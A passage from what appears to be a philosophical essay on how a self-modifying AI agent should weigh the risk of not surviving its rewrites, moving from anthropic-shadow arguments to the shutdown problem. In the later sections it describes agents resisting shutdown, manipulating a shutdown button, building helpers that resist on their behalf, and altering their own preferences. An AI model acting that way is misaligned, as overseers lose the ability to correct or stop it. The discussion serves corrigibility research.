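The dispute matters more for what the successor should believe. Suppose the agent has read the label "A" and the rewrite destroys that evidence. If only present evidence counts, the successor's credence should be 0.8. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that when an agent's evidence deteriorates, the agent should keep the beliefs that its earlier evidence supported. Otherwise, on this view, its beliefs will foreseeably become less accurate, and it will be open to Dutch books and able to manipulate its own evidence. Manipulation is a realistic worry for a program that can edit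 its records, since it could delete the results of failed tests and leave its successor confident in the new code. But even if Schwarz is right, the agent has no reason here to adopt its successor's credences, because the argument only gives the successor a reason to respect the agent's.

### Where the agent can rely on its successor

The formula for the size of the error also shows when an agent can safely follow its successors. If X is equally likely whether or not the rewrite works, the error is zero. An agent that expects its successor to settle a question in number theory can average over the answers the successor might give, because a failed compilation has no bearing on number theory. It needs to be more careful about its compiler, its tests and the quality of its code, since these affect whether there will be a successor to have an opinion. (What a successor could infer from a long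 record of surviving rewrites is a separate matter.)

The successor's credence is also the right one for choices that make a difference only if there is a successor. Suppose the agent doesn't know its compiler and has to leave a file of settings, which it can tune either for code from compiler A or for code from compiler B. A successor with the matching settings is worth 100, and one with the wrong settings is worth 90. With its present credence of 0.5 in each compiler, the agent might think that the choice didn't matter. But anyone who reads the file will have been through a successful rewrite, so the agent should give compiler A a weight of 0.8:

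Settings for A: (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 90) = 98
Settings for B: (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 100) = 92

If the agent is going to rewrite itself, it should therefore leave the settings for A. Whether it should rewrite itself at all also depends on the cases in which nobody will read the file. With the better settings, the rewrite is worth 0.5 × 98 = 49, which is less than 60, so the agent should keep its old code.

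## What a survivor can learn from having survived

Suppose the agent with an unknown compiler rewrites itself anyway, and the rewrite works. The successor is certain that it survived, but it doesn't know how dangerous the rewrite was or how dangerous another would be. If it knew the compiler was B, it could conclude only that it had been lucky, and a second rewrite with compiler B would still have a 0.2 chance of working. Because it doesn't know which compiler it has, its survival is evidence about that, and therefore about the risks of both rewrites.

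### Risk after one success and after several

After one success, the probability that the successor has compiler A is 0.8. The probability that a second rewrite with the same compiler would work is therefore

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

Suppose the successor faces the original choice again, with the same utilities. Rewriting has an expected utility of 68, against 60 for keeping its code, so the successor should rewrite. Its predecessor should have refused the same terms, because its probability of surviving was only 0.5. They should choose differently because the successor has evidence that its predecessor lacked. The predecessor could have predicted this, but it couldn't have used 0.68 for itself, because its probability of surviving both rewrites was only 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

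The successor should also estimate that the first rewrite had a 0.68 chance of working. The rewrite was riskier than the successor's certainty of having survived might suggest, though probably less risky than the predecessor had reason to believe. The predecessor still made a bad decision given what it knew.

Each further success multiplies the odds in favour of compiler A by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Successful rewrites so far | Probability of compiler A | Probability that the next rewrite works |
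|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 |

The last column never rises above 0.8, so even after a hundred successes the next rewrite would have at least a one in five chance of ending the lineage. The row for two successes matches the 16/17 and 13/17 that the agent would get from two successful trials on disposable programs. By this calculation, surviving a rewrite is exactly as informative as watching a trial succeed, although the trial is much safer.

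### The objection that a survivor could not have seen anything else

A failed rewrite leaves no agent to record the failure, so any agent that looks back over its own history will find only successes, whichever compiler it has. It may seem to follow that those successes are no evidence about the compiler, and that the successor's credence in compiler A should stay at 0.5.

If 1,000 agents start alike, about half of them with each compiler, then on average 400 with compiler A and 100 with compiler B survive the first rewrite. After the second rewrite, 320 and 20 are left, and after the third, 256 and 4. If the objection is right, all 260 remaining agents should be undecided about their compiler, even though 256 of them have compiler A.

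The two sides can agree on these numbers and still disagree about what a survivor has learned. The objector thinks the survivor has learned that its history contains no failures, *given* that it exists to examine that history. This had a probability of 1 under either compiler, so it can't favour either. On the ordinary view, the survivor has learned that three rewrites worked, which had a probability of 0.512 under compiler A and 0.008 under compiler B.

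The objector has a better case if a single coin toss gives all 1,000 agents the same compiler. About 512 agents will then survive three rewrites if the compiler is A, and about 8 if it is B. At least one agent is almost certain to survive in either case, and nobody can appeal to the mix of compilers among the survivors, because they all have the same one. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about catastrophic risk, finds that the objection can work in cases like this if each survivor reasons as though it were a random member of a "reference class" that contains only observers at the same point in their history. The post considers this class arbitrary, since a class that included earlier generations would give a different answer. A survivor will also usually know more about itself than that it belongs to such a class. If it knows that it descends from agent 417, for example, it can ask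 how likely that particular agent's line was to last for three rewrites, and the probability of compiler A is again 0.985.

The same post has a more practical test. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If you had learned nothing about the guns, you would have no reason to prefer keeping yours to switching. But a player who plans to keep the first gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun.

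With the compilers, a successor that has to rewrite itself again has a 0.68 probability of surviving if it keeps its compiler and 0.32 if it switches to the other one. Out of 1,000 agents, an average of 340 would survive both rewrites if those that survived the first kept their compiler, and 160 if they switched. Jonas Moss defended the objection in comments on the post, but largely conceded after considering the guns. He thought it looked incoherent to take your existence for granted when you estimate the danger but not when you decide whether to face it again.

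The objection is correct for some survivors. Suppose the operator keeps a backup, repeats a failed rewrite with the same compiler until it works, and then starts the successor without saying how many attempts it took. A successor was bound to appear under either compiler, so its existence is no evidence for A, and its credence should stay at 0.5. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives a human parallel. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is little evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. So a successor needs to know something about how it came to exist before it can draw conclusions from its existence.

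### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply a version of the objection to natural disasters. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth within the last million years, for example, we would not be here to study the impact. They call this range of unobservable events the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes estimates of how often such disasters happen, when based on the geological record, too low.

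In its simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the one inferred from the past. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches 0, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that nobody could survive. They therefore reject the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays.

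A failed rewrite that leaves no agent has Q = 0. On this view, a lineage of self-modifying agents could learn nothing about the danger of rewriting itself from its successful rewrites, however many there were.

Thomas thinks the factor of 5.5 is correct arithmetic for the wrong question. Suppose a lineage has been through 22 rewrites, two of which introduced a serious fault. A serious fault has a 0.1 chance of being repairable and otherwise destroys the agent. The observed fault rate is 2/22, or 1/11. Should the agent multiply this by 5.5 and conclude that half of all its rewrites introduce a serious fault?

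| | If the fault rate is 1/2 | If the fault rate is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 22 rewrites | 0.000002 | 0.15 |
| Chance of exactly two faults, given survival | 0.28 | 0.019 |
| Chance of surviving with exactly two faults | 0.0000006 | 0.003 |

The middle row shows the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. Among survivors, a history with two faults is about fifteen times as common if the true rate is 1/2 as it is if the rate is 1/11. But the top row favours the lower rate by a factor of about 79,000, because an agent with a fault rate of 1/2 would almost certainly have been destroyed. Together, the two rows favour 1/11 by a factor of about 5,000. In general the two effects cancel, and the best-supported rate is the observed one. The chance of surviving two faults is 0.1 × 0.1 whatever the fault rate, so once the agent has counted its faults, its survival carries no further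 information about the rate.

Thomas compares leaving out the top row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging a medical test result without asking how common the disease is. The same analysis covers events with Q = 0. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets only tails, we should think heads is very unlikely. In the same way, a long series of rewrites without a fatal failure is evidence that the risk is low.

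What someone should conclude from an observation depends on everything she knows, including how she came to make it. Impossible observations can still seem to matter in themselves, because if Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, her catch is no evidence about smaller fish. But in Thomas's version of the case, Sarah knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

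To test whether a survivor's position is special, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth under the threat of deadly eruptions, and Jill, who has studied Earth's history from Mars, which has no such threat. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past. But they know the same things about the eruptions, and Jack's only additional knowledge is "I am Jack". Given what they both know, there is no reason for this to be more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so their estimates of the rate should agree.

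The operator watching a rewrite is in Jill's position. The operator should clearly raise their credence in compiler A to 0.8 when the rewrite works. The successor can read the same logs, so its credence should be 0.8 too. This seems the most convincing answer to the objection because it doesn't rely on a population of imaginary agents.

A successor might also worry that it had to survive many rewrites before it could examine its history at all. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall raised a similar worry in 2019 about the long period of evolution that humans may have needed. Thomas replies that if we discover that our existence required a long period without extinction, we also learn that such a period occurred, which is evidence that the risk is low. Likewise, an agent that needed ten rewrites before it could examine its history can still count those ten successes as evidence that the risk is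 low.

### An agent that has lost count

In the earlier paper on objective chance, Thomas reaches similar conclusions from a rule about when credences should match chances. The rule applies to agents whose evidence is "fully self-locating", meaning that the evidence picks out at most one individual and one time in each possible world. A successor that knows it is the first generation after the original meets this condition. By the conditional-chance formula, its credence in compiler A should be the chance of A conditional on one successful rewrite, which is 0.8. This result does not depend on any special principle about the significance of existing.

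The rule also blocks the Doomsday Argument, according to which finding yourself early in human history is evidence that the history will be short. In Thomas's example, humanity is equally likely to end after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. The argument would make you almost certain of the early end, because you were far more likely to be the 70 billionth if there were only 100 billion people. Under the rule, your credence in the early end should be 1/2. Likewise, an agent that hasn't yet rewritten itself should not treat its early place in the lineage as evidence that it has compiler B.

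But a program could easily lose track of its place. Suppose that every lineage attempts three rewrites, each generation runs for the same length of time, and each rewrite erases the generation counter. A successor knows only that it has come through at least one rewrite. For such cases Thomas derives a principle called *Weighting*, which multiplies the chance of each hypothesis by the expected number of positions the agent might occupy if that hypothesis were true. Compiler A produces an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 successors per lineage, and compiler B an average of 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 0.248. Both compilers began with a chance of 0.5, so the successor's credence in compiler A should be

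1.952 / (1.952 + 0.248) = 0.89

In the population of 1,000 agents, there would be 1,100 successors over the three generations, and 976 of them would have compiler A.

*Weighting* implies, as Thomas reluctantly accepts, that your credences should favour worlds that contain many duplicates of you. This is a remote concern for people, but programs are easy to duplicate. Suppose a successful rewrite with compiler A starts ten identical copies of the successor, while one with compiler B starts a single copy. A copy that can't tell which it is should have a credence of 8/8.2, or 0.98, in compiler A. If it reads a serial number and finds that it is copy 1, its credence should return to 0.8, because a success with either compiler would produce a copy 1. Any other number would prove that the compiler was A.

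Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle*, takes a different approach to agents that don't know where or when they are. He assigns objective chances to statements such as "it is Monday", relative to a particular agent, so that even an agent that has lost track of time can match its credences to chances. One of his two methods for finding these chances works backwards from the credence that would be rational. That may be useful for a theory of chance, but it wouldn't help a successor find out what its credence should be.

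### Risks that change from one rewrite to the next

All these calculations assume that every rewrite with the same compiler has the same chance of working. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a later defence of the anthropic shadow, gives a reason to be careful with that assumption. It argues that we are more likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, so a small human action might trigger it, as a touch can burst an overfilled balloon.

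An agent can take this possibility seriously without accepting the anthropic shadow. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.45 in each compiler and 0.1 in a hidden defect, perhaps a store of spare memory that each rewrite uses up, which guarantees three successes followed by a failure. After three successes, its credence in the defect should be

0.1 / (0.45 × 0.512 + 0.45 × 0.008 + 0.1) = 0.30

The probability that a fourth rewrite will work is then only 0.55, compared with 0.79 if there were no possibility of a defect, so the agent should keep its code. The three earlier successes aren't evidence against a defect, because the defect hypothesis predicted all of them. An operator with the same starting credences would reach the same figure, so the caution doesn't depend on the agent's own survival being at stake.

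### Whether survival supports many worlds

An agent that knows it has compiler B can't learn anything about its compiler by surviving, but it might think it had learned something about physics. Suppose a quantum device decides whether each modification succeeds. If there is only one world, the chance of three successes in a row with compiler B is 0.008. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, a successor is certain to exist on some branch after three modifications.

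David Lewis held that surviving repeated lethal quantum trials would support many worlds. This follows if survival has a probability of 1 on that interpretation, as he believed. An agent that agreed with him, and started with a credence of 0.01 in many worlds, would after three successes have a credence of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008) = 0.56

Its credence in surviving a fourth rewrite would then be 0.56 + (0.44 × 0.2) = 0.65. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the agent would make a rewrite that it had refused before its run of luck.

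The operator wouldn't be persuaded, because for someone who is there whether or not the rewrites work, three successes are equally surprising on both views of physics. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the physicist Max Tegmark writes that if many worlds is true, you could convince yourself of it by repeated quantum suicide, but you could never convince anyone else. Peter Lewis suggested that many worlds can't be publicly tested, though Papineau found his argument inconclusive.

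Papineau argues that not even the survivor has evidence for many worlds. As O'Brien sets out the argument in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the many-worlds interpretation guarantees that there will be *some* survivor, but when you survive you also learn that *you* are that survivor, which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, also rejects the premise that survival is certain, and attributes it to a misunderstanding of how probability works in a deterministic theory.

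O'Brien connects Papineau's denial with a dispute about why the constants of physics seem finely tuned for life. Some philosophers explain this by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. On this view, some universes were likely to permit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Roger White objected in 2000 that we know something more specific, that *this* universe permits life, and the existence of other universes doesn't make that any more likely. If Papineau's argument relies on the same reasoning, he can't easily reject White's objection. Yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all indicated that they find a many-universe explanation viable.

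The cases obviously differ, because the person in the experiment existed beforehand and could wonder whether they would survive, whereas nobody was waiting to see which constants our universe would have. O'Brien acknowledges the difference but thinks it relies on a questionable view of personal identity. On Parfit's account, for example, "I" can refer only to the survivor after the experiment, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology. An ordinary measurement is different because you could have found yourself on the branch with the other result. Papineau's argument would work only on an account like David Lewis's, on which you would learn which of several people you had been all along.

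The successor can avoid this difficulty by describing its evidence without using "I". Suppose the operator's log records that all three rewrites worked. Every branch has a log, and most of the logs record a failure, so this entry isn't a tautology. Its probability is 0.008 if there is one world, and its branch weight is 0.008 if there are many. The successor couldn't have read a log that recorded a failure, but Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past either. A defender of David Lewis might reply that the logs on failed branches are irrelevant to what a successor should expect to find. But the defender already relied on that claim to conclude, before the experiment, that survival was certain, so the experiment gives no independent support for it.

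Sebens (2015) treats survival as evidence in a related case. In GRW theory, the wave function collapses at random, at a rate that experiments haven't fully settled. If collapses are rare enough, the universe has many branches for a time, and each collapse destroys branches along with their inhabitants. Sebens argues that our continued survival is evidence against collapses being that rare, and calculates how to use it. Anyone who thinks survivors can learn nothing from surviving would have to ignore this evidence.

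## Whether disregarding non-survival is a false belief or a choice of values

So far we have treated a credence of 1 in survival as a claim about the world, and an agent with compiler B that makes this claim is wrong. But an agent could accept that its rewrite will probably fail and still go ahead, because it doesn't care about outcomes in which it doesn't survive. It would act like an agent that renormalises, and no evidence about compilers or branches would change its mind.

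### Whose outcomes count

Papineau thinks Peter Lewis's conclusion depends on a premise about how to choose. Under this *successors-only premise*, you should weigh the results of a risky choice by their probabilities, but count only the results for your successors. Papineau prefers an *all-outcomes premise*, under which you count good and bad results whether or not you have a successor to experience them. Under this premise, someone invited into the box should count the risk of dying and refuse, just as they should in a single world.

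One possible reason for the successors-only premise is hedonism. If only experiences have value, an outcome in which you have none may seem irrelevant to the calculation. Papineau isn't sure that Peter Lewis reasons this way, but Peter Lewis does specify that you don't care about the suffering of friends and relatives who would mourn you. That stipulation would make sense if he thought only experiences mattered.

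Papineau answers that you can reasonably want your secret garden to flourish after your death, even if nobody will ever enjoy it. Even if experiences were the only source of value, an outcome without them would still be worth less than one with them, which is enough for an expected utility calculation. Papineau adds, much as Wallace does, that the same reasoning would apply in a single world.

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien agrees that hedonism can't be the motive. He says that a defender of quantum immortality discards the outcomes without a successor rather than giving them a value of 0. (With compiler B, the rewrite is worth 20 if the agent values failure at 0, and 100 if it discards failure.) He also narrows the premise to say that agents should consider only their living successors *when assessing utility that comes from personal experience*. Someone who cares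 about a garden or a grieving family should count those things on every branch, at the usual weights.

In this form the premise is much harder to refute. For O'Brien the dispute is now about values, which is why deriving the Born rule from principles of rational choice didn't settle it. You might object that people who ignore fatal branches will achieve their goals less often. He replies that this objection counts failures on branches they don't care about, so it assumes what it is meant to prove. His opponents could add an axiom that a rational agent must care about every branch, but he considers it arbitrary, since nobody needs it to derive the Born rule and no experiment supports it.

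Papineau's premise does have the advantage of agreeing with ordinary thinking about death. O'Brien grants this but gives it little weight, because he would expect a theory as radical as many worlds to change some of our decisions. In a footnote, Papineau argues that our inclinations presumably evolved because they served our ancestors' interests, so a theory is less plausible if it implies that very different inclinations would have served those interests much better. But creatures that ignored fatal risks would leave few descendants on most branches, so we would have evolved to fear death whichever premise is correct.

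Renormalising would be justified if, as a matter of fact, the total amount of a person's consciousness stayed constant when some of their successors died, because the surviving branches would gain what the others had lost. Mallah finds no reason to believe this. On a functionalist view, which ties a mind to the workings of the system that has it, events on one branch can't affect consciousness on another because they have no physical influence there. Without some fact of this kind, the successors-only premise has to be about values, and an agent that adopts it has no reason to change its credence.

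### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Let p be the probability that the agent survives if it takes some option, and let u be the option's expected utility given survival. An agent that renormalises values the option at u. Now consider an agent that uses the true probability p, but also gives non-survival after that option a value of u. It values the option at

pu + (1 − p)u = u

The two agents put the same value on every option they have some chance of surviving, so they always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from those choices alone whether an agent had a false belief or unusual values.

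The values have to be very unusual. For the rewrite with compiler B, the calculation is

(0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 100) = 100

so the agent must value failure at 100, as much as success. In the original example, the same state, with no successor and no old code, had a value of 0. An agent with the original values therefore can't defend the rewrite as a choice of values. If it goes ahead because it is certain of surviving, it has a false belief.

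To reproduce this one decision, the agent only needs to value failure at more than 50, since 20 + (0.8 × 50) = 60. But no fixed value would reproduce all the decisions of an agent that renormalises. Suppose the agent has to rewrite itself using either compiler A or compiler B. If A would produce a successor worth 90 and B one worth 100, an agent that renormalises picks B. An agent using the true probabilities would pick B only if it valued failure at more than about 87. If A would produce a successor worth 20 and B one worth 10, the agent that renormalises picks A, and the agent using the true probabilities would do the same only if it valued failure at less than about 23.

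The value the agent places on leaving no successor must therefore depend on how good the successor would have been. For example, an ambitious rewrite that left no successor would be worth more to it than a modest rewrite that left none. An agent could have such values without contradicting itself, but it is hard to see why it would want them.

An agent can disregard an event without a false belief about its probability if it gives the event a fixed value and can't influence whether it happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other gives heads its proper probability, but receives the same reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. Both will bet on tails at any odds. The second agent's fixed reward adds the same expected value to every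 bet because no bet affects the coin. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself does affect its chance of survival, so a fixed value for non-survival isn't enough to make it disregard that outcome.

### Bets on survival

Philosophers often defend the rule that credences should match known chances by pointing to the bets that other credences would lead someone to accept. Suppose the agent doesn't know its compiler and is going to rewrite itself, so its true probability of survival is 0.5. Someone offers it a ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if it survives. An agent that renormalises values the ticket at 1 and buys it, although by the true probability the purchase has an expected value of

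(0.5 × 1) − 0.90 = −0.40

This isn't a Dutch book, because the seller loses 0.10 whenever the agent survives. No other set of bets would guarantee a loss either, since probabilities conditioned on survival still obey the probability calculus. If 1,000 agents bought tickets, about 500 would survive, gain 50 in total, and be pleased with their tickets. The other 500 would have spent 450 for nothing, and that loss would fall on whoever they left behind, such as an operator who would otherwise have kept the money.

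A harsher test doesn't depend on the price of a ticket. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, discusses agents that give zero credence to something possible. Such an agent might accept a bet in which it loses all its resources if the thing happens and gains nothing if it doesn't. An agent certain of surviving its rewrite might likewise bet all its resources on its survival for no possible gain. But if it cares only about its successors, it can reply that losing the bet is no loss to it. The bet looks foolish only if the agent cares what happens to those resources after its own end.

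We can use this to separate false beliefs from unusual values. Suppose the agent wants the operator's research budget to be large whether or not the agent survives, and the ticket money comes out of that budget and any winnings go into it. An agent that falsely believes it is sure to survive will still pay 0.90. An agent that accepts O'Brien's version of the successors-only premise will count the budget in every case, including those where it doesn't survive, and will pay no more than 0.50. The equivalence in the previous section fails here because the agent, like Papineau's gardener, cares about something that outlasts it.

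The two agents would also respond differently to evidence. Thornley points out that an agent that updates by conditioning can never raise a credence from zero, whatever evidence it receives. An agent that was certain of survival would therefore dismiss a reliable warning that its new code won't run. An agent that didn't care about non-survival would believe the warning and could pass it on to the operator, even if it then rewrote itself.

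### Scoring the credence for accuracy

Another common argument for matching chances is about accuracy, not money. Suppose we penalise a credence c in survival by its squared error, which is (1 − c)² if the agent survives and c² if it doesn't. If the agent has a probability of 0.5 of surviving, its expected penalty is

0.5(1 − c)² + 0.5c²

which is smallest when c is 0.5.

| Credence in survival | Penalty if it survives | Penalty if it does not | Average over all cases | Average among survivors |
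|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A credence of 0.5 scores best on average over all cases, and a credence of 1 scores best on average among survivors. The scores don't determine which average to use, but we have good reason to prefer the one over all cases, because we are scoring the credence the agent has before the rewrite. It has that credence whether or not the rewrite works, so the gap in coverage that defeated Reflection doesn't arise here. An agent that is certain it will survive is wrong in half of all cases, although it never observes that it was wrong.

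This argument won't persuade an agent that is already certain it will survive. The weights of 0.5 in the average come from the chances, but if the agent uses its own credence of 1 instead, its expected penalty is 0. No other credence does better both when it survives and when it doesn't, because its penalty is already 0 if it survives. The argument works against someone who accepts that the chance is 0.5 and wants accurate beliefs, but thinks the survivors' view should determine what to believe.

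The argument does not work against an agent that keeps a credence of 0.5 and doesn't care about failure. Its belief is as accurate as the facts allow, so we can object to its choice only by objecting to its values.

### Paying an agent not to mind being switched off

Designers of AI systems sometimes want an agent to disregard whether it survives. An agent that could better achieve its goals by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. One way to remove this reason is *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses a version in which an agent acts, learns whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again.

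The agent has a utility function N for normal operation and another, S, that rewards shutting down. If S rewards shutdown too little, the agent will pay to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it rewards shutdown too much, the agent will pay to have the button pressed. The designers therefore add a correction to S, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E(N | not pressed, a) − E(S | pressed, a)

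The correction gives the agent what it could have expected to achieve without the shutdown, and takes away what it expects to get from S. If q is the probability that someone presses the button, the expected utility of a is then

(1 − q) × E(N | not pressed, a) + q × E(N | not pressed, a) = E(N | not pressed, a)

This is the earlier equivalence, with the button in place of a failed rewrite. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as it would if it pursued N and believed nobody would press the button. But it doesn't need to believe this. It can know that a shutdown is very likely, and it will shut down if the button is pressed.

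It also has the faults of an agent that renormalises. Suppose such an agent gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a shutdown, so its expected utility rises to 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that rescales over its remaining successors, and therefore adds a routine to delete any damaged one, is doing the same thing.

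Self-modification creates a further problem because the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its shutdown behaviour when it builds new systems or rewrites its own code. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't make any effort to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button. S may penalise that omission severely, but the correction offsets the penalty. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

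### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley has more recently proposed training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's life up to its shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

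Thornley argues that a competent agent with such preferences won't give anything up to change the likely time of its shutdown. He compares it to a customer whose free ice cream flavour will be chosen by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

In another example, an agent wants only to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of an early shutdown after making one paperclip and a 0.1 probability of a later shutdown after making three. If it resists, it has a 0.1 probability of an early shutdown after making none and a 0.9 probability of a later shutdown after making two. An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because it then makes one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

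This looks like the familiar mistake in a case from the philosopher James Joyce, where someone asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather have kept the $10 whether or not your windscreen is smashed, but you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas his agent doesn't prefer a long trajectory to a short one.

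With some further conditions, he derives a decision rule that he calls *Neutrality+*. Suppose shutdown can come early or late, and each has some probability, however small, under every option. An ordinary agent ranks an option X by

P(early | X) × U(X if early) + P(late | X) × U(X if late)

while an agent that follows Neutrality+ ranks it by

U(X if early) + U(X if late)

The designers can weight early and late shutdowns differently by changing the scale of the utilities, but the weights are then the same for every option. Thornley's agent therefore behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, though it can still have accurate beliefs about this. He counts that as an advantage over designs that would give an agent a false belief, such as that shutdown is impossible. Such a belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might discover that it was false. If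 it didn't, it might distort its other beliefs, even about physics, to fit.

Renormalisation removes the term for an early shutdown. To see the difference, suppose that a failed rewrite counts as an early shutdown, and that an agent that keeps its old code has only a tiny chance of early shutdown. The old code is partway through a job, so keeping it is worth 50 even if shutdown comes early.

| Rule | Rewrite | Keep | Choice |
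|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, compiler A | 80 | About 60 | Rewrite |
| Expected utility, compiler B | 20 | About 60 | Keep |
| Renormalised over late shutdowns | 100 | 60 | Rewrite |
| Neutrality+ with equal weights | 0 + 100 = 100 | 50 + 60 = 110 | Keep |

With equal weights, Thornley's agent keeps its old code whichever compiler it has, because it cares about what it will have achieved if shutdown comes early. If the designers gave early shutdown less than 4/9 of the total weight, the agent would rewrite. If it had no job in progress, it would compare 100 with 60 and rewrite even with compiler B. So if a failed rewrite counts as a shutdown, an agent with accurate beliefs can be as reckless as one that renormalises.

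Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so an agent that breaks down has not been shut down. His example is a robot that collects rubbish and will receive the signal at a fixed time. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 0.5 probability of doing work worth 4 and a 0.5 probability of being hit by a car and doing nothing, so crossing is worth 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to do work worth 3, so it waits. By the same definition, a failed rewrite is an accident, not a shutdown. An agent with compiler B therefore values the rewrite at 0.2 × 100 = 20 and keeps its old code, even if it would let people switch it off.

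*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train such preferences into reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to choose at random between different lengths.

These preferences can make an agent perform worse. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that manages someone's money can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100 either way. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it only 1% likely. The expected earnings are about $100 from working and $3 from stealing, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.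 Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making agents perform worse, and that the arguments for catastrophic risk that motivate these solutions need more support.

An agent that follows Neutrality+ may also manage the news, for example by building a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if it gets good news. Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble, because building the robot uses resources. In his example, a cost of $1 is enough to deter the agent.

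Thornley is similarly hopeful about successors. If the agent makes new agents by copying itself exactly, they will have the same preferences, and he thinks it would struggle to make capable agents with different ones. But a rewrite isn't an exact copy. He also acknowledges that his agents violate Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, so someone could offer them a series of trades that leaves them worse off. To avoid this, an agent might change its own preferences and then start to resist shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks people would probably find the least demanding ways of making them easy to notice. The changes would be easier for an agent that can already rewrite its own code.

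## How formal models of self-modifying agents represent the end of the agent

An agent that can rewrite its own code might also change its preferences. A formal model of such a change has to specify whether the agent judges it by the old preferences or the new ones, and whether the agent predicts its later actions from the old code or the new code. The model also has to represent a change that leaves no agent at all, which computer scientists have done with a policy that does nothing useful, code that no longer works, or predictions whose probabilities sum to less than one. These choices affect whether an agent goes ahead with a dangerous rewrite.

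### Judging a change by old or new standards

Everitt and colleagues model an agent whose actions set its next policy or, in a variant, its next utility function, which later versions of the agent act to maximise. There are three ways to calculate an action's value. Let h′ be the agent's history after the action and the next observation, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility. The current utility function and policy are u₀ and π₀, and the ones the action installs are u₁ and π₁. V(h′, π) is the value of everything after h′ if the agent follows policy π.

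| Agent | Value of an action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u₁(h′) + γV(h′, π₀)] |
| Ignorant | E[u₀(h′) + γV(h′, π₀)] |
| Realistic | E[u₀(h′) + γV(h′, π₁)] |

A hedonistic agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install.

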